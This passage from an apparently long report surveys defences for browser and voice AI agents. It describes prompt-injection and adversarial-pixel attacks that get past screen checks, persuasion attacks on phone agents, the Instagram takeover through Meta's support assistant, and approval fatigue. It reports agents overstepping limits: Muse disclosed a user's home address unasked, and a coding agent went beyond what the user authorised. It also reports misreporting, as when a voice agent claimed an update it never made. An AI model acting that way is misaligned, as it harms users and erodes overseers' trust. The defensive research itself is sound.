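| Check | Fake cookie notices caught | Harmless tasks flagged in up to five attempts |
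|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10, in standard image advertisements | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10, in advertisements with their own code | 3 of 17 |

Standard image advertisements carry the label "Advertisement" in the page's code, which DOM Consistency can detect. An advertiser who supplies the code can replace that label with an ordinary cookie notice, so the researchers used the second check, Multi-Modal Consensus, for such ads. Neither result is good enough to rely on. Both checks flagged 3 of the 8 browser tasks, mostly because they mistook real cookie notices for fake ones, and adding Multi-Modal Consensus raised token use to 6.57 times the unprotected agent's.

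How a planner words its searches also affected whether attacks succeeded. Some failed because the plan searched specifically for a button, which a static image advertisement can't contain. Restricting each search to the expected type of element has little downside, though it wouldn't stop an advertiser who can write code.

A second attack got past both checks. The researchers altered the pixels of a banner on a medicines website until UI-TARS picked the wrong link and gave a plausible reason. Nothing on the page or in the answer looked suspicious. They showed this on only one page and one model, whose weights they had, so the result shows that the checks can fail but not how often.

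### Secure-CUA: planning one action at a time

Choudhary and colleagues attacked Foerster's system without needing it to take a different branch, and every line of the plan ran as intended. The plan was to upvote a forum post. A hostile notice in the forum led the quarantined model to return the coordinates of another post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it in 4 of 5 runs.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a secure agent has to protect two things: the choice of action, and the translation of that action into a click. They state the second requirement roughly as

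Target(Ground(a, T, U)) = d, for every U

Here a is the chosen action, T is the trusted part of the screen, and U is the untrusted part. Ground turns the action into clicks and keystrokes, and Target is the object they act on. That object must be the intended one, d, whatever an attacker puts in U.

Secure-CUA meets both requirements by hiding U from the models that choose and locate actions. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field.

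1. A browser extension covers the review and other untrusted regions with numbered placeholders. The form's labels and buttons stay visible.
2. The planner sees this masked screen and writes a short program for the next action only. The program specifies which region to read, what type of answer to expect and how to use it. In this case, it may only type the review's text into "Description".
3. A quarantined model reads the review and returns the text. The software stores it under a reference that the planner can't open.
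4. Another model finds the Description field on the masked screen. The software checks that the field accepts text, then clicks it and inserts the review.

The instruction to use the Title field ends up as ordinary text in the description. The agent then looks at the new screen, masks it and plans the next action.

Secure-CUA's planner can see the site's own buttons, so it doesn't have to guess how the site works. This probably explains most of its advantage over a plan written without seeing them. Across 6,000 runs with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, close to the unprotected agent's 55.12%. Its runs took about three times as long, averaging just over seven minutes per task.

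None of those runs included an attack. The evidence for Secure-CUA's security is a proof, which assumes that the masks cover everything an attacker can write and that the model locating the target is accurate. Even under those assumptions, the proof allows a false answer to determine which branch of the short program runs. If the program contains the instruction "approve the review if it is positive", an attacker can still get a hostile review approved.

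Secure-CUA protects only actions on the screen, as Zhu and Wang note, so other routes to the same effect still need their own check.

### Deciding which parts of the screen to trust

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design. Its planner also sees a masked page, but it works like an ordinary agent and queries the quarantined model when it needs to. Each answer must be a date, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't contain an instruction. On ten websites built for the test, the agent did as well as an unprotected one at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no prompt injections succeeded.

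Choudhary and colleagues object that the planner in the simpler design receives each answer and can then use it in any way, whereas their system, Secure-CUA, fixes beforehand how each answer will be used. Secure-CUA can also copy free text, which accounted for nearly half of its queries. The simpler design returns free text only if the user approves it.

Both designs fail if a hostile region goes unmasked. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the masking rules by hand, from 18 for a forum to 123 for a shop's administration pages. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 per site and suggest that site owners supply them. They also had a model infer the rules from a page's structure, and report that the results agreed closely with human labels on three sites.

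Seip and colleagues got much worse results from that automatic method. On 115 captured web pages, it failed to hide 37% to 44% of the untrusted items that could hold free text. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with everything hidden and reveals only what its rules identify as the site's own content. It exposed none of those untrusted items, but on the same pages it hid 56% to 77% of the trusted ones. Starting with everything hidden is the safer default, because exposing untrusted items breaks the guarantee, whereas hiding trusted ones makes the agent less useful.

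SA-CUA also checks a value before the planner may use it. For example, if an email supplies a colleague's address, the software compares it with the user's contact book. The sender can make the check fail but can't get a false address accepted. In a test with hostile instructions mixed into the task, no attack succeeded against either SA-CUA or Foerster's system, but SA-CUA completed 82% to 86% of tasks, compared with 18% to 28% for Foerster's system.

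### Which tasks suit a fixed plan

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, sort tasks by how much they depend on untrusted content:

| Type of task | Example | Can the plan be fixed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code can process everything | Add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to the basket | Yes |
| A model has to interpret some text, but the steps don't change | Summarise a product's reviews | Yes, though the text can distort the answer |
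| The content determines the steps | Read incoming emails and do what they ask | No |

WebArena is a benchmark of website tasks. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) puts 81% of them in the first group, 19% in the second and none in the third. Real users' requests are vaguer than a benchmark's tasks. The count also depends on each website offering a complete set of trusted functions, and most don't.

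Chow and colleagues built such functions by hand for four test sites. Their agent, Baya, writes a program that calls them, so most operations use no coordinates that an attacker could falsify. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had the same functions but chose each step as it went, and 55.1% for one that used only the browser. Injected instructions never changed Baya's behaviour, but they influenced the other two agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases. Few of those attacks achieved their final goal, even without protection.

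These results suggest that much of the lost ability comes from planning clicks without seeing the screen. Where a site has reliable functions, fixing the plan first may not reduce the number of tasks completed, though Baya took over five minutes per task and the others took about one to one and a half minutes. A dishonest seller could still influence which headphones the agent buys.

Without such functions, a plan written before the agent sees the screen is acceptable for a routine task on a familiar site, if a failed run does no harm and someone can finish the job by hand. Downloading a monthly invoice is one such task. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) likewise recommends full plans for uniform sites with rigid procedures, such as business software, and step-by-step planning for sites that change or depend heavily on data. A full plan is harder to write for an unfamiliar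 site. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to browse the natural products on a medicines website. The right link is two levels down under a general heading, so a planner that can't see the menu has to guess the path.

Masking is the better choice for a site that has many pages and mixes trusted controls with text written by strangers, provided someone maintains the rules. Neither design suits exploratory work across many unfamiliar sites. The invoice firm could let an ordinary agent do that research with no logged-in accounts and no means of paying, and then write a separate request for any purchase.

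None of these designs can make a request to follow whatever instructions appear on the screen safe, because it lets whoever wrote the page choose the steps. SA-CUA returns such a request to the user for more detail before it starts. The firm's owner could replace "deal with the supplier's email" with "download the invoice attached to the supplier's email and save it in the March folder", so that the email's author can't choose the steps.

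## Deciding whose speech is a command and when to act on it

Even a plan fixed in advance starts from the user's request, and a voice agent may not know which of the sounds it hears are that request. One microphone can pick up the owner, a visitor, the radio and a caller pretending to be a customer. Before a spoken order takes effect, the developer needs to know whether the speech was meant for the agent, who spoke, whether that person may order this action, and whether they have finished deciding. Getting one of these wrong can lead an agent to pay the wrong person even when it transcribes every word correctly.

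### Was the speech meant for the agent?

Home assistants traditionally decided which speech to treat as a command before the main model received any sound. A small program listened for a wake word, and some products added a classifier that judged whether later speech was directed at the device. A wake word shows that someone wanted the agent's attention at that moment, but a full-duplex agent may still be listening ten minutes later, when the wake word is only weak evidence that a sentence is meant for the agent.

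*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tests whether audio models can make the judgement themselves. Its benchmark, VGBench, has 1,018 items. In some recordings, a person speaks once to the agent and once to someone nearby, and the agent should act only on the remark meant for it. In others, a person thinks aloud, quotes someone or jokes in words that resemble an order, and the agent should stay silent. The remaining items are pairs in which the same command comes either from the person who started the conversation, close to the microphone, or from a bystander, who sounds further away and speaks after a 0.6-second pause.

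The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Acted only on the remark meant for it | Silent when a person thought aloud | Silent on a bystander's command | Right tool for the user's own command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 39.0 | 57.0 | 1 | 77 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 32.7 | 28.7 | 0 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4 | 68.6 | 7 | 80 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 38.2 | 30.5 | 14 | 53 |
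| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1 | 96 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Step-Audio-R1.1 recognised commands very well but made little distinction between speakers. Kimi-Audio ignored bystanders most often but also missed nearly half of the user's own commands. Audio Flamingo 3 scored zero in the last column because the scoring program doesn't accept its tool-call format.

Fine-tuning on similar examples helped Qwen3-Omni a great deal with bystanders. It stayed silent on 91.3% of bystander commands in a held-out set of 80 and still chose the right tool for all of the user's own commands. When people were thinking aloud, it stayed silent in only 60% of cases, even after a second stage of training.

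The bystander result may not hold in a real office. Zhang and colleagues made the paired commands with eight synthetic voices and didn't reserve any voices for the final test. The trained model also relied partly on distance, since it ignored 60% of the user's own commands when they sounded far away. VGBench counts this as correct because its rule accepts commands only from nearby, but a visitor can get past a distance check by stepping up to the microphone. VGBench also treats whoever starts the conversation as the authorised speaker, so it would accept commands from an intruder who spoke first.

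Some designs deliberately accept stray remarks as orders. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a full-duplex model that starts the music if someone says "play some Beatles songs" while it is talking about something else. That is convenient in a car, where a mistake means a few seconds of the wrong song. The same leniency would be reckless for payments, so the developer should use the permission policy to set how much evidence each effect requires. An order to stop or cancel should need the least evidence, because rejecting one from the owner could be expensive or, with a moving robot, dangerous, while accepting one from a stranger is usually just a nuisance.

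Replying to the wrong speech is less serious than acting on it, but it is common. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer-service calls to agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents should have ignored coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people, but did so between 6% and 57% of the time. In one call, the customer said "give me a moment" to someone else and the agent answered, "Sure, take your time."

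### Who spoke?

Speaker verification compares a voice with stored recordings of the person the speaker claims to be. During enrolment, a model turns those recordings into a list of numbers, e_stored, that describes the voice and not the words. It does the same with the new call to get e_call, and the system accepts the caller if

similarity(e_stored, e_call) ≥ θ

Raising the threshold θ keeps out more strangers but also turns away more customers who have a cold or a bad line. Vendors often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. A low rate can be misleading if the testers used only people speaking in their own voices, because an attacker with a cloned voice is trying to score well on this comparison.

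Voice cloning is now a routine tool. Zhang, Chen and their colleagues used it to produce training conversations for DuplexSLA. But VGBench, τ-Voice and Aegis, a set of simulated attacks on phone agents, do not show how often a cloned voice gets past a speaker check. A firm considering one should ask the vendor for two false acceptance rates, one for ordinary strangers and one for clones made with current software and played over a phone line.

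The second rate could change the decision. Suppose a check accepts 1% of strangers but 20% of clones. If an attacker calls five times and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Repeated calls with one clone would give similar scores, so the true figure could be much lower than this. With a fresh clone for each call, it could be close. Without the vendor's figures, the firm should treat a matching voice as a reason to ask fewer questions about an unpaid invoice, but never as enough to release money.

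A phone agent can ask for better proof:

| Proof | What it adds | How an attacker may still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's number | Deters casual misuse | Forge the number |
| Security answer | Excludes people who know nothing about the customer | Find the answer in a leak or on social media |
| Voice match | Excludes most ordinary strangers | Use a recording or a clone |
| Call back to the number on file | Defeats a forged number | Take over the customer's phone number |
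| One-time code sent to a contact on file | Requires access to the customer's phone or email | Ring the customer and talk them into reading out the code |
| Approval in the customer's app, with the payee and amount on display | Ties the proof to one action | Persuade the customer to approve it anyway, or steal an unlocked phone |

For a large payment, approval in the app is the best of these. It also helps honest callers, since the agent doesn't have to transcribe their details. Ray and colleagues found that authentication was the main obstacle in the failed calls they examined, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. For customers without the app, a call back to the number on file is a reasonable substitute if nobody has changed the number recently.

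### May that person order this action?

Once the agent knows who is speaking, software still has to look up what that person may do. A part-time assistant at the invoice firm might have permission to ask whether an invoice is overdue but not to change a supplier's bank details. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) adds that a recognised speaker may not be entitled to a private answer. In a shared office, it also matters who else will overhear the answer.

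As with the other permission rules, an ordinary program should do this lookup, because a persistent caller can persuade a model to bypass it. Negi and colleagues cite one test, SpeechGym, in which an insistent caller got an agent to change a record without authorisation.

There is very little evidence on how agents handle authority when several people are present. Negi and colleagues reviewed 26 evaluations with more than one possible speaker, and only two checked what had changed in an outside system. Both covered only speech that wasn't meant for the agent, so neither tested whether an agent obeys a colleague who is allowed to talk to it but not to order a payment.

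#### Aegis

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatcher, then used GPT-4o to attack them. GPT-4o played characters such as an impatient customer, a confused elderly person and someone claiming to work for the company. Each character had ten attempts at each type of attack, with up to ten exchanges per attempt. The bank's agent identified callers by phone number and a security answer, such as a pet's name, so the study is evidence about persuasion, not cloned voices.

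Li and colleagues tested seven models in two set-ups. In the first, the agent could read customer records directly, while in the second it could only query the database and receive the results. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models.

| Attack | Direct access to records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
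| Gaining extra rights | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Wasting the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The two zeros make sense. A caller may coax a model that can read the correct security answer into revealing it or accepting a near miss. The model can do neither if the database makes the comparison and returns only "match" or "no match". A caller who already knows the answer would still pass the check.

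Restricting access was much less effective against a caller who asked for something the agent had the power to do, such as raising a credit limit. Attacks that planted false instructions succeeded more often against all five OpenAI and Google models once access was restricted. A firm has to limit what those functions can do, as with the €200 payment limit, and cap how long one caller can occupy the agent.

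I would treat the exact rates with caution. Li and colleagues instructed the bank's agent to "NEVER refuse to help", which probably made it more compliant than a careful bank would want. GPT-4o judged from transcripts whether attacks succeeded, and the newest models tested date from 2025. The paper's description implies 50 attempts for each pairing of model and attack, which can't produce a rate such as 10.4%, so small differences between models mean little. On the other hand, human attackers got past the identity check more often than the automated attacker did. I expect newer models to resist persuasion better, but the case for denying models access to security answers doesn't depend on that.

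#### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* linked the attackers' claims to a series of takeovers, including those of the Obama White House and Sephora accounts. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, includes screenshots in which someone asks the assistant to send a verification code to an email address that isn't registered to the account. The screenshots show an on-screen chat, so the attackers may not have used voice. A phone agent connected to the same account-recovery system would have had the same weakness.

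According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the assistant worked as intended. Because of a bug in separate code, the system did not check whether the email address an attacker supplied matched the one on the account, and it sent a password-reset link to that address. The attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a start date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. In a letter to Nebraska, Meta described its count for that state as an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners.

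Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot, while Meta blames the missing check. Either way, the function that sends the link must compare the address with the one on file and refuse if they differ, whatever the assistant outputs. Meta took the assistant offline, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the check before relaunching it.

Two-factor authentication protected accounts because it required a second proof of identity, which the assistant couldn't redirect. A voice agent needs the same safeguard. If a caller can change the phone number on an account and then receive the security code at the new number, the code doesn't show that the caller owns the account. A firm can require proof through the old number before changing it, notify the customer at that number, and refuse large payments for a few days afterwards.

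### Has the speaker finished deciding?

An authorised person can still change their mind halfway through a sentence. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish the moment when speech seems to have stopped from the commitment boundary, the point at which the agent commits to acting. Silence suggests the speaker has stopped talking, but it isn't enough reason for the agent to commit.

Suppose the firm's owner says, "Send 500, no, 50 to Anna." The times below are illustrative.

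| Time | What the agent has heard | Provisional request | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | "Send 500" | 500, no payee | Open a draft that no other system can act on |
| 0.8–1.5 s | Silence | Unchanged | Keep listening |
| 1.7 s | "no" | Amount withdrawn | Discard everything it prepared with 500 |
| 2.2 s | "50" | 50, no payee | Update the draft |
| 2.8 s | "to Anna" | 50 to Anna | Look up Anna among the firm's payees |
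| 3.8 s | Silence | €50 to Anna Berg | Freeze this version and read it back |
| 7.0 s | "Yes, send fifty" | Confirmed | Cross the commitment boundary and submit the request for authorisation |

The word order gives some protection because the payment has no payee until after the correction. If the owner had said "send Anna 500, no, 50", the agent would have had a complete request for €500 for about a second. An agent that filled in the payee from earlier in the conversation would face the same risk with the original sentence. A model could also combine the two numbers instead of replacing the first with the second, and prepare a payment of €550.

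To handle corrections reliably, the software can number each version of the draft. "No" cancels version one and anything made from it, including a request waiting in a queue. The payment system accepts only the version the owner confirmed. Zhu and Wang's tickets similarly become invalid if the details of a payment change after approval.

A silence timer can mistake the pause after "500" for the end of the speech. Zhang, Chen and their colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 on speech with many hesitations. With a detector that relied on a short silence, the model waited for the speaker to finish in 71.0% of cases and replied after about 1.0 seconds. With one that took meaning into account, the model waited in 90.3% of cases but took about 1.7 seconds to reply.

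Agents can recover some of that time by preparing before they commit to an action. Negi and colleagues' Endpoint Anticipation system predicts when a speaker will finish and starts work on the reply early. It cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds and used 28.4% more computation on guesses. The method suits looking up Anna in the firm's own records, where a wrong guess wastes only computing time, but not sending a request to the bank.

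### The cost of acting early

DuplexSLA shows that acting faster can reduce accuracy. The system processes sound in 160-millisecond slices and can issue a tool call mid-conversation. The paper compares it with a cascade on 900 requests for functions such as air conditioning, music and navigation.

| Type of request | DuplexSLA: accuracy, delay | Cascade: accuracy, delay |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 85.67%, 0.67 s | 89.33%, 2.33 s |
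| Several actions | 75.00%, 0.68 s | 89.33%, 4.71 s |
| Brief remark during other talk | 96.00%, 0.57 s | 95.33%, 1.27 s |
| Average | 85.56%, 0.64 s | 91.33%, 2.77 s |

On average, the faster model would make about 58 more mistakes per 1,000 requests and save roughly two seconds on each request. For requests with several actions, it would make about 143 more mistakes per 1,000. Most people would accept that trade-off for music. For payments, the slower model is worth the extra two seconds, particularly since the owner will spend longer than that listening to the read-back. None of the three types specifically tests a speaker who changes an order.

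Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* with 100 recordings of 12 real people. A speaker might ask for a flight to New York and then switch to Boston. Five of the six systems processed speech directly, and all five sometimes called a tool before the speaker had finished. The rate ranged from 10.8% for GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for Grok. The tools were local imitations, so the calls had no real effects.

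When speakers corrected themselves, the systems completed between 17.6% and 58.8% of the tasks. GPT-Realtime did best. A cascade built from Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech generator did worst despite being the slowest, at about ten seconds per answer, so waiting longer doesn't guarantee that a system will use the correction. The sample is small. Lin and colleagues list 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but the percentages fit a total of 17 tasks, so a single task moves a score by about six points.

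τ-Voice measures whether an agent can carry a whole call through to the right result. Ray and colleagues ran 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks and compared the final state of the database with the correct one. The three voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks in clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

Those agents date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones do better. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast reached 67% in April, which Sierra attributes to explicit reasoning. Scores vary with who runs the test, though. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, the same Grok model completed 52.1% of tasks and GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8%. OpenAI had only just released GPT-Realtime-2, in May, according to its *Advancing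 voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). These results all predate GPT-Live.

A firm choosing an agent should ask for current results, ideally on recordings of its own customers. *DuplexWorld* (2026) offers a broader test, with 156 scenarios in navigation and five business settings. Even when a score is high, the firm should check what the testers counted as success. Negi and colleagues examined one published report in which an agent scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools but got the entire call right, including its details, only 33.0% of the time.

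### From spoken request to verified result

For payments, deletions, door locks and anything else that is hard to undo, the developer can build the following procedure into the software around the model.

1. Hold the request. The agent collects the amount and payee in a draft and lets the speaker correct them freely. Nothing outside the agent can act on the draft.

2. Read it back. "Fifty euros, five zero, to Anna Berg" is better than "Shall I send it?", because it exposes a misheard number, the wrong Anna or a request that came from a hidden instruction in a recording. The answer should be unmistakable. People murmur "yes" merely to show that they are listening, so for a payment the agent can ask the owner to repeat the amount. If the owner interrupts, the software should count only the words that the loudspeaker actually played. Read-back should remain rare enough that people still listen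 to it, since constant requests for approval teach them to agree without thinking.

3. Authorise the confirmed version. Software outside the model checks who gave the order, how strong the proof of identity is and whether that person may send €50 to this payee. If the voice that says "yes" seems to belong to someone else, the agent should ask for approval in the app.

4. Execute it once. After a lost connection, the software repeats the same request, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol, and doesn't create a new one. If the owner says "wait" at this point, the software must try to cancel the payment as well as stop the agent's speech.

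5. Verify the result. A separate query to the bank should show €50 going to Anna Berg's account. Xu and colleagues point out that a completed tool call doesn't prove that anything changed, and that a change doesn't prove that the user got what they wanted. If the bank shows a different amount or payee, the software should try to reverse the payment and alert the owner.

6. Report what the bank shows. In one τ-Voice call, the agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", but it had never called the tool. The developer can prevent this by letting the agent announce success only after the software has verified it. If the bank hasn't answered, the agent should tell the owner that it doesn't yet know whether the payment went through.

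## Asking the user for approval during a session

User approval is a step at which a person allows or refuses a proposed action. Reading a payment back to the owner, for example, catches a misheard order. An agent also takes steps that nobody mentioned, such as opening a second folder or answering a stranger's question, and some of these should wait for approval too. Approval protects the owner only if the person reads the request, and people read less carefully the more often the agent asks.

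### Which actions should wait for a person

An owner can sort actions by how hard they are to reverse, how much value they put at risk, what information they expose and whether the agent has done the same thing before. For the invoice firm, the result might look like this:

| Proposed action | Reversible? | Value at risk | Data exposed | New? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | None | None | No | Let it run |
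| Move 40 invoices to the archive | Yes, with a log | Low | None | No | Let it run and offer an undo button |
| Pay a known supplier €80 | Rarely | €80 | None | No | Let it run within the daily limit |
| Pay the same supplier €80 at a new bank account | Rarely | €80 now, perhaps more later | None | Yes | Ask |
| Email the customer list to an accountant | No | Hard to price | Names and addresses | Yes | Ask |
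| Delete the only backup | No | All the firm's records | None | Yes | Block |

A single bad answer should be enough to stop an action. If the software averaged the four answers, it might allow the customer list to be sent out because sending it costs nothing.

A rough calculation shows when a prompt is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, c the chance that the person notices, L the loss if it goes ahead and k the cost of interrupting them. Asking pays if

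p × c × L > k

Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of the owner's time, worth 10 cents. If the agent misfiles 1% of invoices, each mistake costs €2 and the owner would notice half of them, a prompt saves one cent on average and isn't worth showing. For a €900 payment to a new account with a 2% chance of fraud, a prompt saves €9 on average if the owner would again notice half the fraud. If the owner would notice only one fraud in ten, the saving drops to €1.80. The prompt is still worth showing, but the owner would miss 90% of the fraud, so the firm also needs software that checks the account against the firm's records. This calculation leaves out that each needless prompt probably makes the owner less likely to notice a mistake at the next one.

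Whether the agent should ask for approval also depends on what the user requested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A user who says "Pay the Brandt invoice" has already authorised a payment to Brandt, so asking again adds little if the amount is small and the account is familiar. The agent should ask when it has filled in a detail the user left out. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

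Sometimes only the user has the relevant facts. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for the details of a family reunion. The model cannot determine by reasoning alone whether the sender is a relative.

### The Muse address case

Meta's shopping and errand agent, Muse, launched in September 2026. It asks the user for approval before it sends an email or spends money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) adds that every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

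Later that month, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was outside his house late at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a deal and a pickup, given out his home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived.

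On 28 September, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one that Robb had already given. Meta later contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

A Marketplace message is neither an email nor a purchase, so a list of actions like the one PPC Land describes could miss it. If Robb had approved something broad, such as letting Muse arrange the sale, that approval shouldn't have covered his address. Either way, Muse should have asked separately before disclosing the address, because the disclosure couldn't be undone. It should also have asked separately about the pickup time, since it had no way of knowing that Robb would be at home.

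### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. These figures and the sandbox's 84% reduction in prompts all come from Claude Code, a coding agent whose users see many routine commands. A high approval rate is partly to be expected if most commands are safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people notice a dangerous request. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less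 careful than they would be at work, although the decline over a session is harder to explain that way.

People who tire of prompts also switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command run.

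#### People outside software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which covered email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Seven went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

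The table gives the percentage of prompts that people approved for each unrequested action.

| Unrequested action | Asked every time | After automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 | 84 | 100 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 | 41 | 65 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21 | 30 | 48 |
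| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32 | 39 | 61 |
| Read private messages | 35 | 43 | 74 |

People who set their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that saw every action and 54% for the group with the reviewer. Only the difference from the group that saw every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them took time, and the study found no reliable time saving overall.

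People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the session. The high approval rates in the last column are partly a selection effect, because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompt, which left the more cautious people out of the count. This can't explain the overall result, since the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. People who chose "ask" may have felt that the rule was already a sufficient check, but the study doesn't test this.

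In the group with the reviewer, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with only three that the task required, yet people still approved the unrequested ones 46% of the time. Even a reviewer that spots every problem gives limited protection if it leaves the decision to someone who tends to agree.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. They had no other work to do, saw at most 18 prompts and read plain descriptions of each action, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding. The comparison suggests that a few prompts in plain language work better than many prompts full of commands, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

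#### Janus

Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare ways of involving the user. It runs an agent with interchangeable "permission assistants", which decide when to ask, what to show and what to remember. They tested six assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No assistant was best in every case, and the results depended on whether the simulated users grew tired of prompts.

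Yan highlights assistants that turn one decision into a broader rule. In the Janus tests, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one. For example, a user who approves one email to an accountant may not want the agent to send that accountant everything. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and predicts a user's future choices from past ones. This reduces the number of prompts, but a wrong prediction grants access without the user seeing a request, so predictions are better suited to reading a calendar than to sending money.

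Janus used simulated users, so it can show how a design fails if people behave in a certain way, but not how often real people behave that way.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one in detail. Actions pass through up to three levels:

1. Reading and searching files run without review, as does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
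2. Edits to files inside the current project also run without review, because programmers can normally inspect and reverse them.
3. A second model reviews everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a page don't reach the reviewer. However, the reviewer also can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent at the invoice firm proposed a payment, such a reviewer wouldn't know whether the account number came from the firm's records or a fraudulent email.

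When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

#### What the reviewer misses

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

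In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a set of code changes, but hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and five of them are overeager. On average:

| | Allowed | Blocked |
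|---|---|---|
| 5 overeager actions | 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 | 5 × 0.83 = 4.15 |
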